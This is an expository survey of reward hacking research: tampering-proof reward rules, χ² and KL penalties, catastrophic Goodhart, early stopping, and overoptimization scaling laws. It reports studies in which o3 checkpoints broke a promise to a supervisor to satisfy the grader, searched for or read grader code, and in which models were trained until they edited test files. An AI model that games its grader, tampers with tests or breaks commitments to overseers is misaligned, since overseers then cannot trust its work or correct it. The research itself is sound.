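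Everitt and Hutter suggest obtaining a suitable C by working backwards from the agent's reward predictions in a few states that designers know to be free of tampering. They tried this in a simulation with 20 states, 7 reward levels and 10 candidate utility functions, and knowing two such states was enough. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the reward was stuck at its maximum of 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the restricted agent to untampered states.

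The result is hard to apply to current systems. It covers a single action, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to sequences of actions or to beliefs that agree only approximately. Designers need access to the agent's probabilities, which a trained neural network doesn't usually provide in this form. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the evaluator's original number is correct. If evaluators overrate code that only satisfies the tests, a C derived from their rewards will contain the same mistake, and the rule will let the agent write such code.

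### Errors that training finds

The main objection to the standard is that a reward error can shape an AI even if the AI never predicts the error. In an online discussion of Christiano's proposals, one participant imagined an agent that isn't trying to deceive its evaluator. Its reasoning about an unrelated subject happens to trigger a flaw in the evaluation and earn a high reward, so training makes that reasoning more common. An evaluator who knew everything the agent knew would find no plan to exploit the flaw.

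Whether training exploits an error depends on whether the error persists. In its simplest form, policy-gradient training adjusts the policy after each task by

R(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

Here τ is the trajectory, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces its actions. The symbol ∇ marks the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would make those actions more likely. A higher reward therefore pushes the policy further towards repeating what it did. The average adjustment splits into two parts:

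E[R × ∇ log π] = E[U × ∇ log π] + E[(R − U) × ∇ log π]

If the error R − U averages zero for each trajectory, the last term is zero, and the average adjustment is the same as if the company had trained on true utility, although the noise slows learning. Errors that cancel only across different trajectories can still bias training. If the scorer overrates one kind of code by 15 points and underrates another by 15, training moves the policy towards the overrated kind.

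In the coin example, suppose the agent can't see the coin and currently chooses each fix half the time. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the sound fix, the average push towards that fix is a quarter of the difference between the two rewards.

| Coin | Push towards the sound fix |
|---|---|
| Heads | 8 |
| Tails | −2 |
| Fresh toss for each task, on average | 3 |

Training on true utility would also give a push of 3, so the agent learns to choose the sound fix when the scorer tosses the coin again for each task. But suppose the scorer tosses the coin only once, before training starts, and it lands on tails. Every adjustment then pushes the agent towards the faulty fix, and it learns to choose that fix without seeing the coin or forming a belief about it. The reward still met the standard, because the agent had no way to predict the error at the start of training.

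An ideal reasoner that knew the true utilities and saw enough rewards would work out how the coin had landed. But training can change a policy's habits without giving it a belief about the coin. To cover this case, the standard must require that errors average zero for each trajectory and remain unpredictable from past rewards.

Learned rewards are unlikely to meet this requirement. A fixed reward model always gives the same input the same score, so an error that began as one rater's mistake persists throughout the new policy's training. If the model overrates repairs with long comments, the agent may start to write long comments simply because they led to higher rewards. The same applies to a fixed set of tests that contains a fault.

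### Whether models act on beliefs about the grader

A trained AI may know how its reward differs from what people want without acting on that knowledge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs. They point out that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they count a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

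Doing what the developers want mostly looks the same as doing what the grader rewards, so the researchers separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy uses single quotation marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

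They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how an AI behaves, so that the model can't imitate an example. They also had to set two parties against each other, because in early trials, one model that had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

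Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and small or uncertain on others. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

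They then tested a more important conflict than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but couldn't complete its coding task without breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards completed tasks and the leadership wants honesty. The other condition swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
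|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern. When the documents said that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it had before the fine-tuning, so the documents hadn't introduced the behaviour. Learning instead that the grader rewards honesty made it behave honestly. In one transcript the researchers selected, the model recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise anyway.

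The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a model based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

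The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers also gave the models their beliefs about the grader, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model finds a real reward's errors on its own. It does suggest that a late o3 checkpoint would use those errors if it found them. The experiment doesn't explain why reward-seeking grows during training.

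### Transparency and better-informed evaluators

Transparency is meant to restore Christiano's condition by showing the evaluator how the agent arrived at its action. In the plagiarism case, a record of which pictures the agent looked at would reveal the copy. Copying is much harder to detect if the agent memorized the picture during training, because the information is then spread through its weights.

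The agent could also explain its own work, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and others. But an agent rewarded for a well-rated picture has a reason to leave out anything that would lower the rating. Christiano noted that training an agent both to earn good ratings and to inform the evaluator would need a new method.

Evaluators could instead give a low score to any action they don't understand. Christiano objects that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so the agent would be much less useful. There is also no clear line between actions people understand and actions they don't, since every action has some consequences that nobody foresees.

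To be better informed than the agent, an evaluator has to know every relevant thing the agent knows. Christiano gives the example of an AI that defends a computer network. A person can watch every bit that crosses the network and still not recognize an attack, while the AI may have learned subtle warning signs from its training data. An evaluator who studied the same data might not find the same signs. Thorough evaluation is also expensive. If judging an action costs ten times as much as producing it, the company has to judge fewer than one action in ten to avoid spending more on evaluation than on producing the actions.

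Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognized a test of reward-seeking and sided with users because the models thought graders would reward this.

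Developers can try to correct for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues simulated an evaluator whose beliefs about hidden events they knew exactly, and built those beliefs into the method that infers the reward. The corrected method found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training chose a worse one, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons could show how the evaluator valued each outcome. Where the comparisons contain enough information, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. With real evaluators, developers would first have to find out what each person believes after seeing each possible log.

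A company can also limit what the agent knows, for example by drawing new hidden tests for each task and keeping the scorer's code out of reach. This is why the coin does no harm to an agent that can't see it. But Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for the grader or read its code in up to a third of samples on their reward-seeking evaluations. Hiding the scorer also doesn't help with persistent errors, because training can reinforce behavior that exploits them even if the agent doesn't know they exist.

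For errors of that kind, another participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposals suggested inspecting versions of the model saved during training. If a later version exploited a flaw, developers could return to the last acceptable version, correct the flaw and resume training. The participant expected this to work because training changes a model in small steps, so an exploit should develop gradually. The first critic doubted that future training methods would always be gradual, and noted that a simple training process with enough computing power could eventually find every flaw. Inspection also requires an evaluator who can recognize an exploit that the agent itself can't identify.

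## Measuring correlation and limiting how far training moves

To apply the other standards, a developer has to know which situations the trained AI could bring about, or which errors in its reward it could predict. The correlation standard requires only that R tend to rise with U on the behaviour of the reference policy, which the developer can run as often as necessary. This correlation alone does not limit what a trained policy might do, so Laidlaw and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

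### A correlation of 0.99

To calculate the correlation, the developer weights each state and action by how often the reference policy visits it. Both R and U are then standardized, which means subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average. Then

r = average of (standardized R × standardized U)

An r of 1 means R and U rise and fall together in exact proportion on the reference policy's behaviour, and an r of 0 means they have no linear relationship there. The standard requires only that r be above zero.

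Suppose the coding agent's reference policy produces the five outcomes at these rates:

| Outcome | Reference policy's share | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial fix | 0.400 | 5 | 5 |
| Full fix | 0.299 | 10 | 9 |
| Code that only satisfies the tests | 0.001 | −5 | 10 |
| Altered score record | 0 | −20 | 100 |

Under the reference policy, U averages 4.99 and R averages 4.70, with standard deviations of 3.88 and 3.50. The correlation between them is 0.99. Yet of the first four outcomes, code that only satisfies the tests has the highest R, even though its true utility is −5. This outcome hardly affects the correlation because it occurs only once in a thousand tasks.

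An agent that maximizes R over these four outcomes gets 10 points less utility than the reference policy does on average, so R is hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The altered score record doesn't affect the correlation because the reference policy never produces it.

### Chi-squared divergence and the lower bound

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a new policy has moved from the reference policy by the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between their occupancy measures:

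χ² = sum, over all states and actions, of (new share − reference share)² / reference share

Because χ² divides by the reference policy's probabilities, it grows large when the agent often does what the reference policy rarely does. If the agent always produces one outcome, χ² is 1 divided by the reference policy's probability of that outcome, minus 1. This equals C − 1, where C is the coverage coefficient, so Lee and colleagues' penalty for poorly covered responses, which uses √(C − 1), has the same form.

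The main theorem applies to any policy that never does something the reference policy never does. Writing σ for a standard deviation under the reference policy, it states that

(change in U) / σ_U ≥ (1/r) × [ (change in R) / σ_R − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both changes are measured from the reference policy's average. The proof has four steps:

1. Let D be standardized R minus r times standardized U. This is the part of the proxy that true utility doesn't account for.
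2. Under the reference policy, D averages zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r².
3. The average of D can change only because the new policy visits states and actions in different proportions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, this change is at most √(1 − r²) × √χ².
4. The standardized change in R is therefore at most r times the standardized change in U, plus √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging and dividing by r gives the theorem.

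For the coding agent, the bound separates the good change from the bad one. All changes here are in standard deviations:

| New policy | χ² | Change in R | Lower bound on the change in U | Actual change in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a full fix | 2.3 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Always code that only satisfies the tests | 999 | +1.5 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

The second policy earns more proxy reward, but its bound is far below zero. If a policy ever alters the score record, χ² is infinite and there is no bound.

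A weaker correlation does not give a better guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. That factor falls from 0.87 when r is 0.99 to 0.10 when r is 0.2.

### What the penalty makes the agent do

Since nobody can maximize U directly, Laidlaw and colleagues maximize the lower bound instead. This amounts to maximizing

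return under R − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_R × √(1 − r²)

In the coding example, λ is about 0.51. The best policy under this objective produces a full fix on 99.4 percent of tasks and code that only passes the tests on the other 0.6 percent. Its average true utility is 9.9, compared with 4.99 for the reference policy.

Developers of language models more often use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the sum of new share × ln(new share / reference share). It grows much more slowly than χ² for rare behaviour. For example, if the agent that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of altering the score record changes to always altering it, the KL divergence is only 20.7. With a penalty weight of 1, the extra reward of about 90 points is much larger than the penalty. The square root of χ² for the same change is about 31,600, and under Laidlaw and colleagues' objective the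 agent would alter the record about once in 3.6 million tasks.

The usual KL penalty also compares only the actions that the two policies choose in each state, not the states they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step is close to the reference policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true utility. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but not for a chatbot that gives a single response, because that response is its whole behaviour.

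A penalty that guards against unknown errors also blocks some improvements. If the agent could redesign a faulty module in a way the reference policy never attempts, the theorem wouldn't cover that change, however good the result. At any correlation between 0 and 1, a policy can also be better than the reference policy under both R and U even though no policy has a lower bound above zero. Maximizing the bound then means doing no better than the reference policy, which is safe but makes training pointless.

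### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings where an unrestrained agent hacks its reward:

- In traffic control, where the proxy is average speed, the trained cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moves freely.
- In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin instead of the patient's health.
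- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.
- In chatbot training, a small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger one stands in for true utility.

The proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy in all five. Occupancy measures have no simple formula in large environments, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's and estimated χ² from that network's output.

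The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
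| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up performing worse than its reference policy. The χ² penalty improved results in all five environments, while the KL penalty on actions made almost no difference in the pandemic simulation and slightly worsened glucose control. For the chatbot, the two penalties differ only in their formula, and their results were close. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the larger reward model because they found that it could also be hacked.

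These results show what the penalty can achieve when someone knows how strong to make it. The researchers picked the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer with a real task can't do.

### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if a few outputs have enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true utility plus an error and examines how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with a power law such as 1/t³. It is light-tailed if that probability falls at least as fast as some exponential.

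They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The policy copies the reference policy almost all the time, but slightly more often produces an output with a gigantic score. In the following calculation, the new policy exceeds the threshold t with probability 10/t, which adds roughly 10 points or more to its average score:

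| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, power-law tail (1/t³) | KL divergence, exponential tail (e^−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in proxy reward falls almost to zero, while with the exponential tail it stays near 10. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy's true utility must approach the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them approaches zero. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the output gets no better, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

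The problem remains if developers penalize the KL divergence between occupancy measures instead of actions, and a similar split appears if they accept any output whose score is above a high threshold. A χ² penalty works better. In the power-law example, χ² rises from about 10,000 at the first threshold to about 100 million at the last. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in proxy reward to σ_R × √χ², so the gain can't be large relative to σ_R when χ² is small. This limit requires σ_R to be finite. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the correlation isn't defined either.

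A KL penalty needs more than light tails to be safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if utility and error are independent, both are light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(R/β), where the reward R is utility plus error. This factor equals e^(utility/β) × e^(error/β), and because utility and error are independent, the error term doesn't change how strongly the utility term favours high-utility outputs.

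Real errors are unlikely to be independent of utility. Even if they average zero at every level of utility, selecting for high scores can fail to find the best outputs. For example, if a scorer makes errors only on middling outputs, those outputs will supply most of the extremely high scores, and selecting for high scores will keep choosing them.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text that the larger model overrated. A policy that output the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence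 of about 13 but gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

These are small models by current standards, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible text. The theorem proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would probably not produce one. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. An AI that already gets huge scores from rare hacks can then gain more by making the hacks more extreme, and can stay at the target by letting the quality of its other responses fall.

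Putting an upper and lower limit on the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward has a lower limit would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one that already reaches the limit.

### The geometry of training on a proxy

A developer can change the objective by adding a penalty, or can stop training before true utility starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why true utility often rises first and falls later. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy roughly in the available direction that raises the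 proxy fastest.

If the angle between R and U is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of R also raises U. Eventually the policy reaches a face, usually because some action's probability has fallen to zero. To keep raising R, training must then move along the face, which may lower U.

We can illustrate this with only three of the coding agent's outcomes: no change, the full fix, and code that only satisfies the tests. Suppose the agent starts by producing each equally often.

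| Stage | No change | Full fix | Only satisfies the tests | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Reaches the face | 0% | 47% | 53% | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | −5 |

At first, training replaces "no change" with both full fixes and code that satisfies the tests without being a full fix, which is good on balance. Once no tasks end in "no change", the proxy can rise only if the test-satisfying code replaces full fixes.

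Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between R and U. Before each step, the developer compares how much proxy return the step would gain with how far it would move the policy, and stops training as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of R)

The threshold for stopping depends on the length of the training reward R, calculated after removing the part that affects all policies equally. Once the gain in R per unit of distance drops below this threshold, further training would lower at least one possible true utility within the angle θ of R. This gain never increases along the steepest path, so stopping as soon as it drops below the threshold gives the best worst-case result among the policies on that path.

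In the example, R has a length of 7.79 and makes an angle of 84 degrees with U, which puts the threshold at 7.75. The first stage gains 7.79 per unit of distance, so it may go ahead. Sliding along the face would gain only 0.71, so training stops before that. This avoids the fall to −5, but it leaves the agent with a utility of 2.1, whereas a full fix on every task would have been worth 10. The rule would let training continue only if θ were below about 5 degrees.

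Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the tests. With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer's limit on the angle is too low, the rule may not prevent the fall.

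### Which states should count

The angle doesn't depend on a reference policy, and it treats every combination of state and action equally, including those that no sensible policy would visit. In the discussion under *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post that introduced the paper, John Wentworth argued that a limit on the angle assumes away the real problem. Wentworth's example was a British bounty on dead snakes, which was a reasonable measure until people began farming snakes to collect it. After that, it didn't even approximate what the British wanted.

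One of the paper's authors replied that the two rewards in such a case look close only on ordinary behaviour, and that the angle between them would be large. Another participant found equal weighting strange, since two rewards might agree on a vast number of improbable states and disagree on the few likely ones. The author answered that equal weighting shows whether the agreement generalizes, but acknowledged that the numbers the method needs are hard to estimate.

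The choice of weights can reverse the verdict on a reward. For the coding agent, where each outcome counts as one action, the cosine of the angle is simply the correlation with every outcome weighted equally:

| Weights | Correlation between R and U |
|---|---|
| The reference policy's shares | 0.99 |
| The first four outcomes equally | 0.06 |
| All five outcomes equally | −0.87 |

Equal weighting exposes errors that the reference policy's behaviour hides, but the result depends on how someone lists the outcomes. An engineer who split the full fix into a hundred variants and left the other outcomes unchanged would get a different result for the same reward and agent. The reference policy's shares don't have this problem, and a developer can measure them by running the policy. They are more practical, provided that something else keeps training away from the behaviour they leave out.

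Another commenter suspected that the stopping rule would end training too soon to be useful. If a video game agent earns points for moving right, early training makes it more likely both to advance and to fall into a pit. To be safe for someone who wanted the character to fall into pits, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. Someone pointed out in reply that a small enough θ excludes a preference so opposed to the proxy, but didn't think any of the existing ideas for finding θ were good. Yet another commenter doubted that training a language model is similar enough to steepest ascent in this space for the explanation to apply.

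### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, return to the correlation standard. They consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever is worst for it.

There is a simple way to see the answer. Any such reward, once standardized, equals

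r × (standardized R) + √(1 − r²) × W

Here W is a standardized quantity that has no correlation with R. An adversary who wants to hurt the policy can choose W but not the first term. If p is the policy's standardized change in R, the worst possible change in U, in standard deviations, is

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Subtracting p² removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy already reflects, which can't affect W. The resulting bound is tighter than Laidlaw and colleagues'. For the agent that always produces a full fix, the bound rises from 1.02 to 1.08 standard deviations, while the actual change is 1.29. For code that only satisfies the tests, it rises only slightly, from −3.15 to −3.13.

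Liu and colleagues tested the method in the same five environments. Their main version earned more true reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the pandemic and glucose tasks and less on the other three. Its advantage was in worst-case return. In traffic control, with r set to 0.3, that return was 268 standard deviations below the reference policy's average, compared with about 51,000 below for the older method at the corresponding penalty.

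Even the better figure is no guarantee, because the trained policies scored below zero at every value of r in all four environments with published results, while an exact copy of the reference policy would score zero. These figures also leave out states that the reference policy never visited, where the adversary could make the reward arbitrarily low. Part of the problem was the network that estimates how far the policy has moved. Training it more thoroughly reduced the share of steps that Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering robot spent on unfamiliar states and actions from about 2.5 in 10,000 to 0.3 in 10,000.

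A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic task. This excludes bizarre rewards and lets designers see which feature weights would do the most harm. The version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the training list. It can't protect something people value if designers forgot to include it.

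The value of r also matters a great deal. In traffic control, the reference policy's true reward was −1,004. Liu and colleagues trained policies with nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9, and only those trained with 0.3 and 0.4 did better, with true rewards of about −750 and −733. The other seven did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when nothing is known about r.

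### Estimating the correlation without seeing true utility

No one can calculate r exactly, because U is unobserved. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of the reference policy's states and actions for which the true reward is known or can be obtained. The developer computes the correlation between the true and proxy rewards on that sample, with a confidence interval, and can use the lower end of the interval to be cautious. In most real tasks, careful expert judgements would have to substitute for the true reward. Because the sample can be small, experts can spend much longer on each case than ordinary raters do.

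A small sample can easily miss the cases that matter. Suppose experts examine 100 of the coding agent's tasks and find 30 with no change, 40 partial fixes and 30 full fixes. A sample of this size has a 90 percent chance of containing no code that only satisfies the tests. The estimated correlation is 0.998, and the standard method (Fisher's z-transformation) gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.996 to 0.998, which excludes the true value of 0.989.

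This small difference matters because the bound depends on √(1 − r²), which is about 0.085 at the lower end of that interval and 0.147 at the true correlation. With the estimated figures, a move to code that only satisfies the tests appears to lower true utility by at most 1.2 standard deviations, but it actually lowers it by 2.6. The usual confidence interval is unreliable here because it assumes that the data roughly follow a bell curve, with no rare outcome far from the rest.

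Expert judgements may also differ from true utility. If the experts see only test results, they measure how well the proxy matches human-expected utility, and a high correlation may just mean that the proxy and the experts share a blind spot. A developer can allow for this using a general fact about correlations. If the proxy has correlation *a* with the experts' judgements, and those judgements have correlation *b* with true utility, then

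r ≥ a × b − √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, r could be as low as 0.62. The developer still has to estimate *b*, perhaps from older repairs whose real quality became clear after a year of use.

For future work, Liu and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid relying on a single estimate of r. For each possible r, the developer would compare each policy's worst-case return with the best that any policy could achieve at that r. The developer would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall across all values of r is smallest.

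Engineers can search for rare outcomes instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample. They can look for code that only satisfies the tests, ask experts to judge it, and add it to the sample, weighted by its probability under the reference policy. They can estimate that probability from the model's output probabilities. In the example, adding that one outcome with a weight of 0.001 brings the estimated correlation back down to 0.989.

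## Testing a learned reward model

Most developers who train a reward model on human judgements check how often it agrees with people about which of two outputs is better. They rarely estimate its correlation with true utility. The agreement check is easy to run, but on its own it is a weak predictor of the policy that training will produce.

### Fitting the model and counting correct rankings

To fit a reward model for language tasks, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt and record which one a person preferred. Training then makes these choices as probable as possible under the standard choice formula. For each pair, this means lowering

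loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−gap))]

where the gap is the reward for the preferred output minus the reward for the rejected one. A gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 and a gap of −2 gives a loss of 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher reward. Some benchmarks compare one preferred output with several rejected ones and require it to get the highest reward.

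The result depends heavily on where the pairs come from. Once in a thousand tasks, the coding agent's reference policy from the correlation example writes code that merely satisfies the tests. R ranks 99.7 percent of pairs correctly when testers draw pairs of different outcomes from this policy's work, but only three of ten when they count each possible pair of the five outcomes once. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error, so an altered score record would lower it equally whether it received 11 points or 100.

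### The rise and fall of gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies what a policy loses by optimizing an imperfect reward model. In place of people, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and recorded the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

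They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. As optimization continued, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, even while the proxy reward was still rising. These curves fitted the results:

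- Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples, and falls to zero at d = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

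Simple random noise can't explain the fall. If gold reward and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

points of gold reward, which is always positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

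Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons ranked pairs hardly better than chance. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that collecting new labels and retraining the proxy in k rounds would increase the final gold reward by β × d × ln k, if α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add together.

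The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the experiment measured only how badly a proxy predicts its evaluator's judgements and left out the evaluator's own mistakes. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

### What later work changed

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with this approach, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made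 it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. A response suits a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, then

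gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit on divergence alone gives the term with K, and the other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer has no information about any others. The best possible policy therefore picks the best of roughly 2pM suitable responses, and the expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln N) above their mean.

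If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The useful divergence budget grows with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most 0.69 more units of KL divergence. Keeping the budget fixed as data accumulates gives up possible gains, but raising it faster than this risks overoptimization.

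Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Log M fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M. The experiments selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, and the rule still needs testing with human labels and with policies that developers train.

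### Accurate models that train slowly

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be of little use for training. If all the likely outputs have nearly the same reward, policy-gradient training hardly changes the policy.

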